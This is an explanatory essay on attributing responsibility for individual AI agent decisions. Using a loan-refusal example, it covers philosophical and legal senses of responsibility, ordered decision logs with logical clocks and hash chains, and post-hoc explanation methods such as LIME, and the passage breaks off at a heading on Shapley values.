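# Attributing responsibility for individual AI decisions from records, logs and explanations

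## What it means to attribute one AI decision

When an AI decision has harmed someone or someone has disputed it, attributing the decision means establishing what produced it and who is accountable for it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers all study this, but they often mean different things by "responsible".

Attributing a decision has become harder with the spread of agents, which are models that choose and carry out actions through software tools, alone or with other agents. An agent reaches a decision through a series of steps, each of which is one action, such as a model call, a document retrieval, a tool call or a human approval. The ordered sequence of steps that ends in one decision is a run (many papers say "trajectory"). The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that when an agent causes harm, investigators need to find out which system was responsible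 and under whose authority it acted. It describes the technical means of doing so as still at an early stage.

Take a bank that uses such a system to handle loan applications. One applicant's run has seven steps:

1. An agent plans the work.
2. It retrieves an outdated copy of the applicant's credit file. The copy lists a default (a debt the applicant failed to repay) that the credit bureau has since deleted.
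3. It summarises the file and drops the file's date.
4. A scoring model returns a risk score of 70. The bank refuses anything above 60.
5. A checking agent, whose task includes checking dates, passes the file.
6. A credit officer confirms the refusal after nine seconds.
7. A tool call sends the refusal to the applicant.

Suppose the score would have been below 60 without the deleted default. The refusal was then a mistake, which could plausibly be attributed to any of four steps. Step 2 introduced a false fact into the run. Step 3 removed the sign that the fact was old. Step 5 was meant to catch this kind of error but didn't. At step 6, a person could have stopped the refusal but let it through. The scoring model and the final tool call worked as the bank had set them up to. Choosing among the four steps requires first saying what kind of responsibility is at stake.

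### Four senses of "responsible"

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The distinction comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and the four senses lead to quite different answers about the loan.

In the causal sense, an actor is responsible if it was a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause must be a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Here, the refusal follows from the old file, the scoring model with its cut-off, the checking agent's pass, the officer's confirmation and the tool call together, but does not follow if any one of them is removed. All five are therefore causes, including the two that worked properly. The missing date belongs in the set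 only if the checking agent or the officer would have acted on a date they could see, and we cannot tell that from the list of steps. Nearly everything in the run therefore counts as a cause. Identifying a single responsible step requires a stricter test, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes two defensible ones that pick different steps of the same run.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties of a position. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is not a legal person and, in their view, not a moral agent either, since it cannot choose to act otherwise. The checking agent failed at its task of checking dates, so step 5 stands out in this sense. The officer also had a task, and probably duties. But Porter and colleagues say that a role, to be reasonable, should be clearly stated, suit the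 context, be achievable with the actor's abilities and support, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. If the bank hands its officers hundreds of files a day, with summaries that carry no dates, the officer's role is not achievable, and whoever designed the review becomes the focus.

Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation, and only people and institutions can bear it. In common-law countries, the standard way to seek compensation is a negligence claim. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covered. An applicant would bring such a claim against the bank, or perhaps against the firm that supplied the retrieval tool. Step 2 is relevant as evidence of a breach, since a lender that works from old copies of credit files may have failed to take reasonable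 care. The claim could still fail, because a court might find that the bank owed no duty of care to someone it turned down.

Moral responsibility has two layers in this account. An outcome is attributable to a person who helped cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. The person is also accountable, meaning a fair target for blame, if they fell short of a duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. The officer's nine seconds might mean carelessness, or they might mean that the bank left no time for anything better, and we can't tell which from the number alone. The summary also contained nothing to arouse suspicion. Porter and colleagues warn here of what Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a wider system, much as part of a car absorbs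 a crash.

These senses depend on one another. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for both liability and moral responsibility, and a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for liability. An investigation can therefore sensibly start with causes, but it must establish more than causation to assign liability or moral responsibility.

The officer's confirmation also raises the question of whether the bank is still responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distributes responsibility by distinguishing between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and an execution. In the loan run, the score of 70 is the prediction, the refusal that follows from the cut-off is the recommendation, the officer's confirmation is the decision and the tool call is the execution. On this view, an organisation that has a human make the decision has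 added a control but has not transferred its accountability to that human. This seems right for the loan, because the bank, not the officer, chose the cut-off, the data source and the pace of review.

### Steps, agents, decisions, systems and organisations

Anyone attributing responsibility, in whatever sense, has to choose a unit of attribution, which is the thing the responsibility attaches to. The best choice depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

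To fix a system, it is most useful to know which step caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define failure attribution as identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed task, and say that this gives clues for debugging. For example, an engineer who knows only that the bank wrongly refused a loan has little to work with, but once they learn that the summary lost the date, they can require every summary to include one.

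The applicant mostly wants redress, so the unit of attribution is the individual decision. To get the refusal overturned, the applicant only needs to show that it rested on a default that no longer exists. The remedy is the same whether the retrieval, the summary or the check was at fault. If the same error appears in a thousand applications, the unit becomes the system, because the question is then whether the bank should keep using it.

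Punishment and compensation require a target that can change its behaviour or pay, which today means a person or an organisation. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will need to identify both the human principal behind an AI's action ("thin" identity) and the AI agent itself, as a stable unit with coherent goals ("thick" identity). They reason that agents already make decisions no human reviews, that competent agents will respond to sanctions that get in the way of their goals, and that a sanction deters only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved. In the loan run, it is hard to see what a sanction would fall on, because the planning agent and the checking agent could be two copies of one model, and both might cease to exist when the run ends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run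 by AIs, whose property the law could take. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, start from the position that AI systems cannot be liable, which is also the current law.

Repairing a system and punishing someone for its error can each happen without the other. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a hiring algorithm that ignores women's cover letters. If a programmer can fix the algorithm, the fix prevents a repeat whether or not anyone deserves punishment for the original error. Similarly, a fine on the bank may satisfy the applicant's sense of justice but leave the date missing from the next summary.

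### Records and explanations

Each of these inquiries needs evidence about what happened inside the run, and some of the steps are opaque. In a black-box model, people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot read how the model gets from one to the other. Large language models are the main example. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* calls it a surprising fact that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

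One response is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's decision produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. For example, the explanation for a score of 70 might be "a recent default". An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision. A reasonable-sounding explanation may not be faithful, and even a faithful one may not identify the problem. In this case, the default did raise the score, but the problem occurred two steps earlier.

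The alternative is to keep evidence during the run. A decision record is a stored account, made at the time, of what a step received, what it produced, under which rule and on whose authority. For step 3, it would hold the dated file that went in and the undated summary that came out. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, uses the term more narrowly, for the record of one ruling on one disputable claim, and observes that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome but less often keep a record of which rule somebody applied, to which material and with what limits. Brandes argues that even when people write an accurate record after the event, readers have no way of knowing that it isn't a rationalisation. An ordered log is a sequence of decision records whose order an outsider can recover and check. An investigator could use one to establish that the date went missing before the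 scoring model ran, which might remain a guess if the records were unordered.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Even with perfect evidence, there might be no one to hold responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The rule depends on control, because it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could neither know nor influence. People lose some of this control when machines learn. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on what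 it had learned after landing. The responsibility gap is the class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, so morality and law have to deal with the gap.

Parts of the loan case fall outside this gap, because somebody at the bank could have kept the credit files current and somebody set the pace of the officers' work. Step 3 is the best candidate for the gap, since presumably nobody told the model to leave out dates and nobody could have predicted that it would do so on this particular file. Yet the bank could have known that summaries lose details. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar argument against Matthias. If a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, they had no control at that moment, but they took a known risk and are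 responsible for it. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The problem of many hands, which is much older than AI, fits the loan better. Thompson (1980) gave it that name in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, arguing that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the group collectively, because both distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson preferred to ask what each person caused and what they willed. At the bank, this would mean asking those questions separately about the officer, the engineer who built the retrieval tool and the manager who approved the review process.

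Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands are easily confused, but they call for different remedies. In a responsibility gap, as the handbook chapter explains, nobody is morally responsible. With many hands, people are responsible, but it is unclear who, for what and how far. The chapter's example of many hands is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Better records can help to work out who was responsible in such a case, for what and how far, but they cannot close a responsibility gap, because there is no responsible person to find.

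Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. He uses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. The driver would still do something badly wrong by walking away and calling it bad luck, and the child's parents may demand an answer. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything right. Several people can meet this condition at once, and each can be fully responsible. Having made only a small contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer but does not remove it. On this view, the officer, engineers and managers who contributed to the wrongful refusal and had a duty to guard against such refusals all owe the applicant an answer.

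How far this refutes Matthias depends on the kind of responsibility in question. The people Kiener holds responsible owe an explanation, and perhaps an apology, but need not deserve blame. Matthias was asking who could justly be held responsible in a stronger sense that includes censure and legal liability. Both could be right about the same case if many people must answer for the decision but none deserves punishment. Having so many people answerable also creates a practical problem for the applicant, since each can truthfully point to a step someone else took.

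There are four main views on how to attribute responsibility for an AI decision. The first is to record every decision in order during the run, so that an investigator can later find the step responsible. The second is to accept black-box models and use other methods to explain their decisions afterwards. The third, held by people who distrust such explanations, is to use models whose reasoning people can check directly. The fourth is to stop looking for a particular step and hold the people and organisations behind the system responsible, whichever part of it failed.

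## The case for recording every decision in order

The idea of recording every decision comes from aviation. Flight recorders appeared in larger aircraft in 1958, and investigators use them to reconstruct crashes. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and autonomous systems that would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators need such a recorder to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so establish who is responsible. Jirotka later wrote for bidt, a German research institute, that all robots "and some AIs" should have one. The name can be confusing because people can open and read an ethical black box, while the term "black-box model" refers to a model whose workings they can't inspect.

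Guidance on AI agents now contains a similar principle, usually called auditability. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. To make this possible, developers have to log each tool call with its parameters and result. Where they can, they also have to log the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved documents influenced its choices. When agents from several organisations work together, whoever coordinates them has to keep the separate logs consistent.

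### Why start with records

In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) describes accountability as a relationship in which one party answers to another for certain outcomes. Kroll argues that the second party can't judge the answer without a record of what happened, so someone has to keep one.

Kroll thinks AI makes this more pressing. Engineers usually write down a rule in advance, then build the system and verify that it follows the rule. With machine learning, the details of the rule emerge from training, so nobody can examine them beforehand in the usual way. People may also disagree about what the rule should be. A lender, a regulator and an applicant may never agree on a definition of fair lending, but they could agree on how to review a particular refusal afterwards, provided there is a record to examine. Kroll adds that the record must describe what the system really did,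 that nobody may alter it before the review, and that outsiders must be able to verify both. Otherwise the party under review could fake compliance, and there would be no oversight.

Lawyers have long experience of reviewing officials' decisions without being able to see into the officials' minds. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, draw on English administrative law, under which judges review the decisions of public bodies. Judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision, not whether it was right, and officials have no general duty to give reasons. The official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on information that is factually wrong, and may take advice but must not hand the whole decision to somebody else. Cobbe and colleagues want to borrow this method of review, though they don't propose to impose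 these standards on private companies. They call a system "reviewable" if the people responsible for it keep the records that such a review needs.

The method works well on the loan run. The bank relied on a default that no longer existed, which is a factual error in the input. The officer took nine seconds, so a reviewer can question whether a person decided anything or the bank had in effect left the decision to software. A reviewer can make both points without knowing how the scoring model turns a file into a number. Kroll compares this to how we treat a bureaucracy. Nobody asks it to explain its decisions in terms of its officials' neurons, and such an explanation would be useless.

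Some experimental evidence also comes from *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), in which volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory staged an accident with a recorder running. They acted out a story about two warehouse workers, Paul and Mike. Paul wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. The two scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. Two more volunteers, who had not seen the script, investigated by interviewing everyone involved and reading the log, which was designed to hold twelve readings for every second.

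The witnesses disagreed about the box. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, while the manager suspected that Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement. In the log, every reading dropped to zero at the time of the fall, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. Mike also accused Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him during the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at that moment, which counted in Paul's favour, but a fault that day had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle sensor data, so the investigators could not be confident either way.

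This was a single accident, staged by people who had designed the recorder, and a total loss of power is about the easiest fault to spot in a log. Even so, the investigators got a firm answer to one question but only a weak hint on the other, largely because one group of readings was missing. They also needed the interviews to learn that Paul had ignored advice and not waited for a supervisor, which no sensor on an exoskeleton could have detected.

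### What a decision record contains

For the loan run, a useful record of step 5, in which the checking agent passed the file, might look like this:

| Field | Record of step 5 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Run 48213, record 5 |
| Position | 5 |
| Step whose output it used | Step 3, the summary |
| Actor | Checking agent |
| Model version | Checker 2.3, with instructions version 14 |
| Input | The undated summary, in full |
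| Output | "Pass" |
| Rule version | File checks, version 9: the credit file must be at most 30 days old |
| Authority | The head of credit risk, who authorised the agent to pass files |
| Time | 14:02:10 on 12 March 2026, by the checking machine's clock |

The input and the rule are the most informative fields here. An investigator learns from the input that the checking agent never had a date to check, and from the rule that it should therefore have refused to pass the file. So step 5 failed by accepting a summary without a date, which an engineer would fix differently from a failure to notice an old date.

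The version numbers matter because banks change their rules and models. If the limit was 90 days in March and the bank cut it to 30 in June, an investigator in July without the version number might judge the March step by the June limit. The authority field links the step to a person who can answer for it. If Brandes is right about what organisations neglect to keep, the rule version is probably the field most likely to be missing.

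Published designs differ from this list. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard that requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, but only once for the whole robot. The standard has a field for each decision the robot makes, such as a code for turning left with the reason "obstacle detected". Both the field and the reason are optional, so a manufacturer could comply and record no decisions. That may be tolerable for a robot whose movements investigators can compare with its sensor readings, but not for a loan, where the decisions are most of what there is to record.

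Cobbe and colleagues ask for more than the table contains, including what information the software presented to a human user and in what form. They also insist on recording what actually occurs, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. The bank's manual presumably requires the officer to review the file, but only a record made at the time would contain the nine seconds.

They also extend record-keeping well beyond the run, to twelve stages from procurement and the definition of the problem through to audits and disclosure. A log of a single run doesn't cover this wider history. An investigator couldn't tell from the seven records why the bank set its cut-off at 60 or decided to work from stored copies of credit files, and would need minutes, contracts and test results to find out.

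### One record for each decision

Another question is how much activity one record should cover. When the checking agent runs, its software opens network connections, retries failed requests and reads temporary files, and an ordinary software log may have a line for each. Most of these events are not decisions in any sense that matters to the applicant. A log made up of such events is long and contains no decisions that anyone could be held responsible for.

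Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a design whose log uses a better unit, the ruling on a proposed change. Several agents each see part of the system's shared data, but none can change it. They propose changes to a "meta-agent", which sees all the data and checks each proposal against rules that must always hold. If the rules would still hold after the change, the meta-agent makes it and logs an approval. Otherwise, it logs a rejection or a referral to a human, with the reason. Sterling proved that each ruling adds exactly one entry to the log, that nothing else adds any, and that entries never change.

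Sterling illustrates the need for this with two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 and agent B can spend $60,000, so either purchase alone is within the budget. If both agents act at once, each seeing only its own accounts, they spend $105,000. A shared log of events would then show two purchases that each look fine and no decision to overspend. Under Sterling's design, one purchase goes through and the log records that the other was refused because of the budget.

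A full record is valuable largely because it includes refusals. If the checking agent had first declined the applicant's file and then approved it on a second attempt, an investigator would want to see both entries.

At the bank, this design might leave no entries for steps 2 and 3, because retrieving a file and summarising it don't obviously change any shared data. Those are two of the four steps that could plausibly be at fault. The bank could solve this by treating the applicant's case file as shared data, so that adding the retrieved copy or the summary to it requires a ruling. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the rules are good, as Sterling acknowledges. If nobody had written a rule that summaries must carry dates, the meta-agent would approve the undated summary and log the approval correctly.

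### Putting the records in order

Filling in the position field is simple if the loan run's seven steps happen one at a time, but steps often run in parallel on different machines. The scoring model and the checking agent both use the summary, and neither uses the other's result, so a sensible engineer would run them at the same time. The log then has to combine records from machines that have no common counter.

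Sorting the records by clock time can fail to give their true order. Clocks on different machines disagree, which is why the robot standard stores the robot's own time as well as the recorder's. Busy systems also produce many events with the same time stamp, according to the Rutgers course notes *Logical clocks*. In the robot standard's sample log, the user's commands "Halt" and "Run" both carry the time 08:40:27.100, although seven other records stand between them. This is surely a copying error, but an investigator with only the time stamps couldn't tell whether the robot was under orders to stop or to move.

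Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to define order without clocks. Lamport treats a system as a set of processes that send each other messages, and writes a → b for "a happened before b". The relation holds in these cases:

- a and b occur in the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
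- a → c and c → b for some event c, so that the relation carries along a chain.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the two events are concurrent, and nothing in the system determines which came first.

Each process keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and raises it between any two events. Every message carries the sender's current number. A process that receives a message raises its counter above both its previous value and the message's number. If a → b, a always has the lower number.

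For example, three machines exchange three messages in part of the loan run. The scoring machine also assembles the case for the officer. The checking machine's clock is three seconds slow. All counters start at 0.

| Event | Machine's own clock | Logical clock |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser sends the summary to the scoring model (message 1) | 14:02:11.0 | 1 |
| Summariser sends the summary to the checking agent (message 2) | 14:02:11.1 | 2 |
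| Scoring model receives message 1 | 14:02:11.2 | 2 |
| Scoring model returns a score of 70 | 14:02:11.6 | 3 |
| Checking agent receives message 2 | 14:02:08.3 | 3 |
| Checking agent passes the file and reports this to the scoring machine (message 3) | 14:02:10.0 | 4 |
| Scoring machine receives message 3 | 14:02:13.2 | 5 |

An investigator who sorted these events by clock time would see the checking agent pass the file a full second before the summariser sent the summary. They might reasonably infer that the agent had worked from the original file, which included the date, and had ignored the date. Step 5 would then look much worse than it was, and step 3 would seem not to have misled the checker. The logical clocks show that the the pass came after the summary arrived. Message 2 carried the number 2, so the checking agent's counter jumped from 0 to 3 on receiving it, and the agent passed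 the file at 4.

A lower number alone does not prove that an event came first. The score has the number 3 and the pass has the number 4, but no chain of messages leads from one to the other, so they are concurrent. The checking agent had no information about the score of 70 when it passed the file. Lamport breaks ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes to get a single list, and other lists would be equally valid. Listing scoring as step 4 and checking as step 5 is therefore partly a convention. A log needs both the step's position and the field naming the step whose output was used, but the field is more informative.

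Clock times are still worth keeping. Lamport warns that the order computed from messages can differ from the order people perceive, because people also communicate outside the system. If a manager telephoned the officer to press for a faster decision, the log would contain no message about the call, and an investigator could place it in the sequence only by its time.

### Detecting changes to the log

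The bank keeps the log, and if the refusal ends in a dispute, the bank may wish the log were different. Engineers deal with this using a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length called a digest. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different digest, and for good hash functions nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the digest of each record depends on the record itself and on the digest before it:

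h_k = H(record_k, h_(k-1))

where h_0 is an agreed starting value.

Suppose someone at the bank deletes record 5 to hide the faulty check. The log now contains records 1 to 4, 6 and 7, with their stored digests. An auditor recomputes h_1 to h_4, and all four match. The next record is number 6, so the auditor computes H(record_6, h_4). This differs from the stored value, H(record_6, h_5), so the check fails at record 6. If the culprit had left record 5 in place and changed "pass" to "fail", the check would have failed at record 5.

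Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a log of this kind for agents that work across organisations, and added a digital signature to every entry. In a short test, they altered the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and the digest of the tool's input, and also tried forging a signature. Their verification program detected every change at the affected entry. Adding an entry took about 24 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model call takes. By contrast, the robot standard specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record, which can detect accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately edits a record can compute a matching checksum.

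The program did not detect missing entries at the end of the log. If the bank deletes record 7, records 1 to 6 still verify, because nothing in them indicates how long the chain should be.

A bigger weakness is that the bank could rewrite the entire log. It could change record 5, recompute h_5, h_6 and h_7, and give the auditor a chain that passes every check. Nguyen and Husain accept that signatures don't prevent this if the bank holds the signing key. They suggest independent witnesses, hardware that protects the key, or anchoring the log outside the organisation. A simple way to anchor it would be to print h_6 on the refusal letter (h_7 wouldn't work, because record 7 describes the sending of the letter). The digest would be meaningless to the applicant, but the bank could no longer alter records 1 to 6 without contradicting the applicant's letter. The bank would have to print a digest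 on every letter, since by the time a dispute starts it may already have a reason to falsify the log.

A digest cannot help if nobody wrote the record. In Kroll's example, the operator of a computerised lottery can run a correct program millions of times in private and pick the run with the winner they want. An engineer at the bank could likewise rerun the checking agent until it passed the file and log only the last attempt. A hash chain also preserves false entries as securely as true ones.

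Sterling's design reduces the problem of missing records, because agents can change shared data only through the component that writes the log. In the ethical black box, by contrast, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can never interfere with the robot. The drawback is that the robot keeps working when the recorder misses something, as the exoskeleton did when the muscle readings were lost. A bank that adopted Sterling's approach would presumably have to stop deciding loans whenever its log was down. Stopping seems acceptable for loans, but perhaps not for a robot that is holding a heavy box above someone's head.

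### Events and causes

The main objection to relying on records is that they can show what happened without showing why. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that a recording of a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. This may be right for the robots it discusses, which have a dedicated component for ethical reasoning. It is much less plausible for the agents in the loan run. Even if the bank saved every number inside a language model at the moment the model dropped the date, nobody could read the reason from those numbers.

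The order of events helps rule out causes, but it doesn't supply the missing ones. In Lamport's theory, a → b means only that a could have affected b. The planning in step 1 happened before everything else in the loan run, yet no one suspects it. Order does rule out the score as an influence on the check, because no message carried it there.

Even a large collection of accurate records can lead an investigator to the wrong cause. Kroll describes researchers who trained models on hospital data to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk because they had survived more often in the data. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospital had sent all such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment explained their survival. An investigator comparing thousands of loan logs could make a similar mistake. If the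 files that officers confirmed fastest contained the most errors, haste might be to blame, or the bank might have been sending the worst files to its busiest officers.

Defenders of records can reply that nobody can test for causes without them. To find out whether the deleted default pushed the score above 60, someone has to run the scoring model again on the same summary with the default removed. They need the exact summary and model version, and researchers have begun to specify what else a record must contain for such a replay. I think this argument justifies keeping logs, but it also implies that reading the log is only the start of the investigation.

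Even when the cause of a failure is known, it may still be unclear who was responsible. Kroll recounts the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine crashed while trying to fit a number into a format too small for it. The subroutine kept the rocket balanced on the ground and had no purpose in flight, but it had been left running in case of a short delay to the launch. Although the failed step was known precisely, the inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, test engineers and managers, many of whom could have exposed the problem, and no individual was held directly responsible.

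### The costs of logging

Storage is a serious constraint for machines that record continuously. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, after which new data overwrite the old. In the robot standard's sample log, one camera records an image of 307,200 characters every ten seconds, or about 2.7 gigabytes a day. Overwriting makes sense for crashes, which are noticed at once, but it would not work for loans, because an applicant may take months to discover that the default was an error.

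Text takes up little space. If each record in the loan run needed 10 kilobytes, a million applications would need 70 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The vast storage that Cobbe and colleagues warn recording everything can require is mainly a problem for logs of every software event, which is another reason to prefer one record for each decision.

Privacy is a harder problem. The records contain details of the applicant's finances, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that they could be revealing if leaked and could attract police or surveillance agencies. They recommend encryption, strict access control and a log of who has viewed which records. In the loan run, the credit bureau deleted the default, but an append-only log would keep it indefinitely as evidence of the bank's mistake. The applicant needs that evidence in a dispute but would otherwise probably want it deleted.

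As a compromise, the bank can put only digests of the sensitive material in the chain and store the material itself elsewhere, where it can later be deleted. Nguyen and Husain's log holds digests of tool inputs so that an auditor can check the log without seeing private data. But once the bank deletes the original, an auditor can tell from the digest only that something was there. Digests also give little protection to values that are easy to guess. Anyone can compute the digests of all the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and see which one matches an applicant's score, unless the bank combined the score with a secret random value before computing its digest. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that even without the contents, a log can expose which organisations deal with each other and how often.

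Reviewers can also have too many records to use effectively, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as a "transparency paradox". They recommend keeping information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review it. Kroll similarly advises working out what oversight is necessary before choosing what to record.

Keeping only some records can mislead investigators about where the problem lies. A bank may find it easy to time its officers to the second but tedious to store the date of every credit file it retrieves. If it logs only what is easy to record, the log will include the officer's nine seconds but not the date of the outdated file, and an investigator who relies on it will probably blame the officer.

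## The case for explaining a black-box model afterwards

A complete log of the loan run would contain the summary given to the scoring model and the score of 70 it returned, but not the reason for that score. People who hold the second view think the bank can find the reason later, even if nobody can read the model's workings. It can vary the inputs, see how the score changes, and infer which facts the score depended on. They also argue that we rarely ask more than this of human decision-makers.

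### What we ask of people

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, examined when American law makes people explain their decisions. They found little consistency. A judge who passes a criminal sentence has to give reasons, but nobody can compel a jury to. Until 1969, a couple in California had to show adultery, desertion or some similar wrong to get a divorce, and now they needn't explain themselves at all. What the law wants from an explanation varies much less. It should answer at least one of these questions:

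- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

An investigator can often answer all three questions without examining the model's internals. If they suspect that race affected a loan decision, they can resubmit the application with only the race changed. A different outcome shows that race affected the decision, and the lender does not have to reveal any trade secrets. The explanation also has to be true of later decisions. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was decisive and their income then rises, they can reasonably expect to get the loan.

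The test is harder when the sensitive fact is not an input. A model can infer an applicant's age or gender from shopping data, and an auditor can detect this only if somebody has collected the ages and genders to compare. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also expect difficulty when a dispute involves a factor that the system's builders did not consider. A person can usually refine an explanation on request, whereas an AI system may need new training data first.

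People are notoriously inaccurate about why they did things, and they respond to social pressure. An AI system, by contrast, can store its inputs exactly and run again on them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that, for now, an AI system should have to provide an explanation whenever a human would, and to a similar standard.

Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's blog post, takes the comparison further by asking whether a loan officer knows how much her view of the economy influenced a refusal, or why she doubted that an applicant's side business would last. Lawyers on a hiring committee may each give a different reason for the same job offer. The post distinguishes five kinds of explainability, of which two matter most here. "Rationale explainability" means identifying the main drivers of a decision, and "model explainability" means knowing how every factor was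 weighed. Debevoise thinks a refused mortgage applicant needs rationale explainability, along with an account of the data and the process, but not model explainability, which human lenders can't provide either.

This is a law firm's opinion, supported by analogies rather than experiments. And if people report their own reasons badly, that is a reason to trust their explanations less, not to accept equally bad ones from software. A quirk in the scoring model also does more damage than a loan officer's, because it affects every applicant rather than only the files that officer handles. The better argument for the second view is that the bank can run its model on a thousand altered applications, which it could never do with an officer. A model's explanation could therefore be more reliable than a person's, if the method that produces it is sound.

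### Local surrogate models

To compare the methods, suppose that the applicant's default and short credit history are the only facts in the summary that affect the scoring model's output.

| Default | Short history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 |
| Yes | No | 40 |
| No | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 70 |

Separately, the default adds 20 points to the score and the short history adds 10, but together they add 50, so it is unclear how much of the score to attribute to the default.

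One approach is to replace the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly for applications like this one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For the loan, it would work like this:

1. Make many copies of the summary, each with some of the facts removed at random.
2. Run the scoring model on every copy and note the score.
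3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies matter most.
5. Present the numbers in the formula as the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the original model, π weights inputs by their closeness to the case being explained, L measures how poorly g approximates f near that case, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

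Suppose the weighting is so narrow that copies with both facts removed barely count. The best formula then gives 40 points for the default and 30 for the short history. It reproduces the scores of 70, 40 and 30 exactly, but predicts 0 for an applicant with neither problem, whose real score is 20. Ribeiro and colleagues accept such errors because they want an explanation that is accurate near one case, and think a readable one that is accurate everywhere usually can't be achieved. If all four combinations count equally, the formula instead gives 30 points for the default and 20 for the short history. The explanation therefore depends on how close a copy has to be to the original to count.

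LIME can still find serious faults and help engineers see what to fix. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right about 94% of the posts it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

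The method works less well for refused loans. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo point out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that a refused applicant may be very different from the accepted applicant chosen for comparison. In that case, a formula accurate only near the refused applicant can't explain the gap between the two.

### Shapley values

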